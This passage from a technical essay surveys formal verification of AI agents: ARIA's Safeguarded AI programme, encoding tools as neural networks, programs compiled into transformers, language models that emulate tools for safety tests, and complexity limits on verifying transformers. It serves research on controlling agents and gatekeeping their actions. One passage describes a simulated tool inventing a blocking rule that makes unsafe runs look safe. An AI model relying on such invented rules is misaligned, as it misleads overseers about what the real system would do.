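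Some problems can be restated to avoid the difficult part. The proposal on DNA synthesis machines that Hatfield-Dodds discusses comes from a paper by Omohundro and Max Tegmark that predates the one by Dalrymple and colleagues. Omohundro replies that they never meant to compute which DNA sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the gatekeeper would ensure that the machine produces nothing else. The proof does not establish that the listed sequences are harmless. The board judges that when it draws up the list, just as someone has to judge who can be trusted when drawing up the list of approved addresses.

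### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, one of its aims is to produce certificates that a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification. Earlier sections covered this kind of proof for small systems.

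The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore saw less need for a dedicated team to train AI for the programme's tools, and ARIA stopped selecting one shortly before applications closed. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains, but let the existing ones finish.

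In May 2026, Ammann, who had by then taken over as director, published a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning to open-source tools for formal modelling and proof. The tools will be applied first to cybersecurity, then to physical systems as they mature. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The empty log field in the PocketFlow experiment is a small example of what auditors would have to catch.

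By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight new cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. The projects are meant to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. They range from the code on Android devices to the containment of AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its new focus avoids much of the dispute about world models, because software is already a formal object. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

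## Tool-using agents: tools represented as neural networks

If a verifier keeps the tools as code and assumes the language model can return anything, it can prove that the code blocks certain actions, but nothing about which actions the model chooses. To prove anything about those choices, it needs the model and its tools in one formalism. The model is already a neural network, so one option is to represent the tools as neural networks too.

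### A finite tool as a table of ReLUs

Suppose a tool has finitely many states and accepts finitely many actions. Write the state as a one-hot vector s, which has a 1 in the position of the current state and 0 everywhere else, and write the action as a one-hot vector a. For every state i and action j, the network needs one unit,

ReLU(sᵢ + aⱼ − 1),

which equals 1 if the tool is in state i and receives action j, and 0 otherwise. A linear layer then adds up the units that lead to each next state. This encoding is exact for any finite tool.

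A tool with 1,000 states and 50 actions needs 50,000 units per step, and most software has far more states. A folder of 30 files, each marked public or secret, has 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. With 50 actions, the table would need about 54 billion units per step.

A binary encoding stores one bit per file and computes the new bits with logical operations. For bits p and q,

- "p and q" is ReLU(p + q − 1),
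- "p or q" is p + q − ReLU(p + q − 1),
- "p differs from q" is p + q − 2·ReLU(p + q − 1).

An action that marks one chosen file as secret now takes 30 ReLUs, one "or" per file. The network is smaller only if the tool follows short rules, as most programs do, because a transition table without any pattern has no small circuit.

The smaller network can be harder to verify. In the table, fixing the action makes every unit linear, equal to sᵢ if the action is j and 0 if not. The verifier therefore needs at most 50 cases per step, however many states there are. In the binary circuit, the units stay undecided until the bits are fixed. Treating a bit as any number between 0 and 1 also creates false counterexamples. If p is 0.5, the formula for "p differs from p" gives 1, although no bit differs from itself. The verifier has to split each bit into 0 and 1, so with 30 bits it must check all billion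 states in the worst case.

For a tool with 1,000 states, using a model checker that runs the policy in every state is simpler than using either encoding. A network encoding is useful when the policy also receives inputs with too many possible values to list, such as text.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that translates programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. An operation that moves information between positions in a text becomes an attention layer, and an operation on a single position becomes a block of ReLUs. If the inputs can take only finitely many values, this block is a lookup table like the one above. For numbers, the block only approximates the operation with a piecewise-linear function. Lindner and colleagues wanted to test interpretability tools on networks whose mechanism was known.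 Their transformers leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most language models.

Tracr makes a new network for each program, while other constructions implement a whole computer in fixed weights and take the program as data. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) describes a transformer whose only instruction is to subtract one stored number from another, store the result, and jump to a given line if the result is not positive. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough to compute anything a computer can. The transformer's output becomes its next input, so longer programs need more passes but no more layers. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) builds the same machine from ReLU layers without attention. This design would suit a MILP, but the network handles only one bit per pass.

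*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) implements 22 kinds of instruction in eight layers and adds a compiler for part of the C language. In each pass, an attention layer finds the instruction whose address matches the program counter, later layers fetch the operands and subtract, and others store the result and choose the next instruction. The standard version has room for a program of 928 instructions and, judging by its layout, 64 bytes of data. A Sudoku solver takes 284 instructions. Turkcan also describes an interpreter by Tzamos for WebAssembly, a code format that web browsers run.

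Several projects in 2026 added such machines to Qwen3.5, a family of open language models. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) lists a 32-bit processor and a file system among them. Simon Willison (2026) describes another project, in which Drew Breunig used an AI model to compile the processor of a Nintendo games console into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that runs Super Mario Bros. very slowly.

| What the weights compute | Size |
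|---|---|
| One-instruction computer, transformer | 10 layers |
| One-instruction computer, ReLU layers only | 23 layers, applied once per bit |
| WebAssembly interpreter | 7 layers, 36 numbers per position |
| Computer with 22 instructions | 8 layers, 4.7 million weights |
| Six-digit arithmetic inside a language model | 1.1 to 2.4 million nonzero weights |
| Story generator inside a language model | 40 layers, 5.7 million nonzero weights |

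How exact these networks are depends on attention and rounding. Turkcan proves that the subtraction layer is correct and checks it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. But ordinary attention gives every position some weight, so the values it fetches are slightly off. The last layer rounds any stored value within 0.1 of 1 or −1 to that number, which works as long as the errors stay within that margin. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, replaces the weighted average with a lookup that returns only the latest exact match. He proves that such transformers can simulate a standard model of a computer, with a depth that grows with the number of bits per memory word.

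Rounding matters because many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents every whole number up to 256 but not 257. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) writes arithmetic circuits into two language models. A carry is guaranteed to be correct if the error in the value that determines it stays below 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, Sah bounds the error below 0.15 for values up to 81, so the carries are provably correct. In bfloat16, the bound exceeds 0.5 for values above 28, and beyond that the evidence comes from tests. On 1,200 six-digit problems in bfloat16, one model got 99.17% right and the other 100%. With the circuits in 32-bit arithmetic, both got 100%.

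Verifying a tool that runs on a compiled processor would take a lot of computation. Each instruction takes a full pass through the network, so a tool call of 1,000 instructions becomes 8,000 layers on Turkcan's machine. If the data determine which instruction comes next, the verifier also has to follow every possible path through the program.

Compiling the function directly avoids this. An earlier project ran a small story generator as a program on a processor inside Qwen, which took about 25,000 passes per character. Chawla and Dhiman trained their own generator to use only small whole numbers and on-off units, so that its layers fit directly into Qwen's. It needs one pass per character. The restrictions made it worse at predicting text, at 1.145 bits per character versus 0.894 for the earlier generator. Its output matched that of a separate whole-number version in runs of 300 characters,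 though Chawla and Dhiman note that this check is not exhaustive.

### Language models that imitate tools

All these constructions need a tool whose rules someone can write down. A language model can imitate a tool from its description alone. It receives the agent's call and writes a reply the tool might have given. Ruan and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for safety tests in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. Their system, ToolEmu, imitated 36 tools that can do serious harm if misused. Human evaluators judged that 68.8% of the failures it found could also happen with real tools.

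Later simulators also produce training data. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a language model plays both the tools and the human user, guided by reference conversations. Agents trained on this simulated data scored higher than GPT-4 on average across the benchmarks. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) produces training data with a free 8-billion-parameter model, and explicitly does not require the simulator to reproduce the real world.

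*MCP-Persona* (2026) measures how closely simulated tools match real ones, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures, with 14 tools from the office application Lark. Before each test, the researchers restored the state the real tool had been in, so that a missing user account would not count against the simulator. A simulator based only on the documentation returned generic error messages instead of the server's own codes and formats, while code based on the tools' observed behaviour reproduced the real structure.

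Even 50 perfect matches would be weak evidence to base a proof on. If the recordings are independent and typical, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 70% chance of receiving at least one wrong reply.

Errors in the tool's state can matter more than errors in its messages. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can replace real environments, cites earlier work in which predictions became less accurate as more interdependent parts of the state changed. According to *GlobeBench* (2026), EnvSimBench also covers cases where a simulator blocks a valid action because of a rule that the real environment doesn't have.

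Suppose the mail tool from the previous section has no list of approved addresses, but a language model imitating it blocks an attempt to send a secret file to a stranger. Every simulated run is then safe, even though the real tool would send the file. Invented rules like this remove from the simulation the behaviour that a safety proof has to cover.

Mistakes by a neural network that stands in for a tool matter less in testing and training than in a proof, because a developer can check a suspected failure or a trained agent on the real tool, whereas a proof provides no specific run to replay. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a score based on whether a language model can tell a synthetic environment from a real one, but a convincing reply can still report the wrong outcome, so realistic replies do not make a proof more reliable.

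For the pendulum, a proven error bound turned a surrogate into an over-approximation. Text has no equally useful measure of error, because "sent" and "not sent" differ by only one word but mean opposite things. The verifier could consider every possible reply from the tool, but then it would not need the simulator.

### How large a transformer a verifier can handle

Even if the tools can be encoded exactly, the query must still include the language model. In the braking study, attention roughly doubled the computation per proof for a network of only 112,000 parameters.

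Part of the difficulty is the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes exact bounds for this step, given a known range for each score. Suppose attention averages the values 0 and 1, and both scores can lie between 0 and 1. The average is largest when the value 1 has score 1 and the value 0 has score 0, which gives e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. With more tokens, the average is still largest when the higher values have their highest scores and the lower values have their lowest, so the method only has to find the cut-off between the two groups. With 100 tokens, this leaves about 100 combinations to try instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The bounds are exact for one attention step, but the score ranges come from earlier layers and may already be loose.

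*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends proofs to BERT-tiny and GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The proofs cover properties of individual attention heads, such as which token receives the most weight over a set of similar inputs. They do not establish what the whole model does.

Another method uses an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. A brute-force proof requires running the transformer on every input, or 16.8 million runs for four numbers between 0 and 63. A shorter proof can use the fact that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. It takes less computation but yields a weaker bound, partly because small errors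 that the explanation leaves out add up.

*BlockCert* (2025) scales to TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, by solving an easier problem. It copies each block of the transformer into a simple format and certifies how closely the copy matches the original. Because the copy has the same weights, the two differ only in numerical details. The certificates do not cover all inputs, and they do not show that the model satisfies a safety property.

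Current models are much larger. The open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Willison, about 23,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) takes methods for spreading large models over many processors and applies them to verifiers. More memory helps fit a network into the verifier but does not tighten the bounds. According to *Vertex-Softmax*, existing guarantees at the scale of large language models cover filters around the model, averages over prompts, or individual runs, but not the network's worst case.

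### What complexity theory rules out

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether any text makes a given transformer output "accept". Searching for a counterexample is a question of this kind, with "accept" standing for a violation. They prove the following:

- If texts can have any length and the precision is unlimited, no algorithm can answer the question for every transformer.
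- If texts have a maximum length, the question is decidable. It is NP-complete, like the same question for ReLU networks, if the size of the problem includes that whole length. If it includes only the digits needed to write the length down, the question is NEXPTIME-complete, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm.
- If the transformer uses a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, the question is decidable for texts of any length but at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

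Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove that this question is EXPSPACE-complete for their version of fixed-precision transformers, which means that answering it can require an exponential amount of memory. The same is true of deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts. Both problems are hard because a small transformer can describe a set of texts whose smallest finite-state machine is doubly exponentially larger. Growth of 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds 4 billion at n = 5, so translating the transformer into a finite-state machine for a model checker is not practical in general. Replacing transformers with state space models, another kind of sequence network, does not help much, because *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports similar results for them.

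These results describe the worst case. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet programs solve thousands of these verification problems in the annual competition. For a particular language model, the more immediate obstacles are its size and loose bounds.

### Stating a property over text

A verifier also needs precisely defined sets of inputs and bad outputs. Some rules about text are easy to state, such as Sälzer and colleagues' example that every key from one list must be followed by a value from another. The rule "the mail does not reveal the secret" has no such precise definition, because the model can paraphrase the secret or hint at it.

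Including the tools in the composed model lets the property refer to the tools' state instead of the text, as the rule about the log did in the mail example.

The inputs remain difficult, because an attacker can write anything. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁵⁴ sequences of ten tokens. Verifiers for images usually allow a small change to every pixel, and verifiers for text can allow a small change to the vectors that represent words. But most of the resulting vectors match no text, while a paraphrase may lie far outside the allowed range. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* found that a small range around a sentence could not distinguish two attention heads in BERT-tiny, while sets of five paraphrases could.

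Restricting the agent's input to a short form with fixed fields avoids the problem. Ten fields with four options each give about a million possible completed forms, few enough for a developer to run the model on every one.
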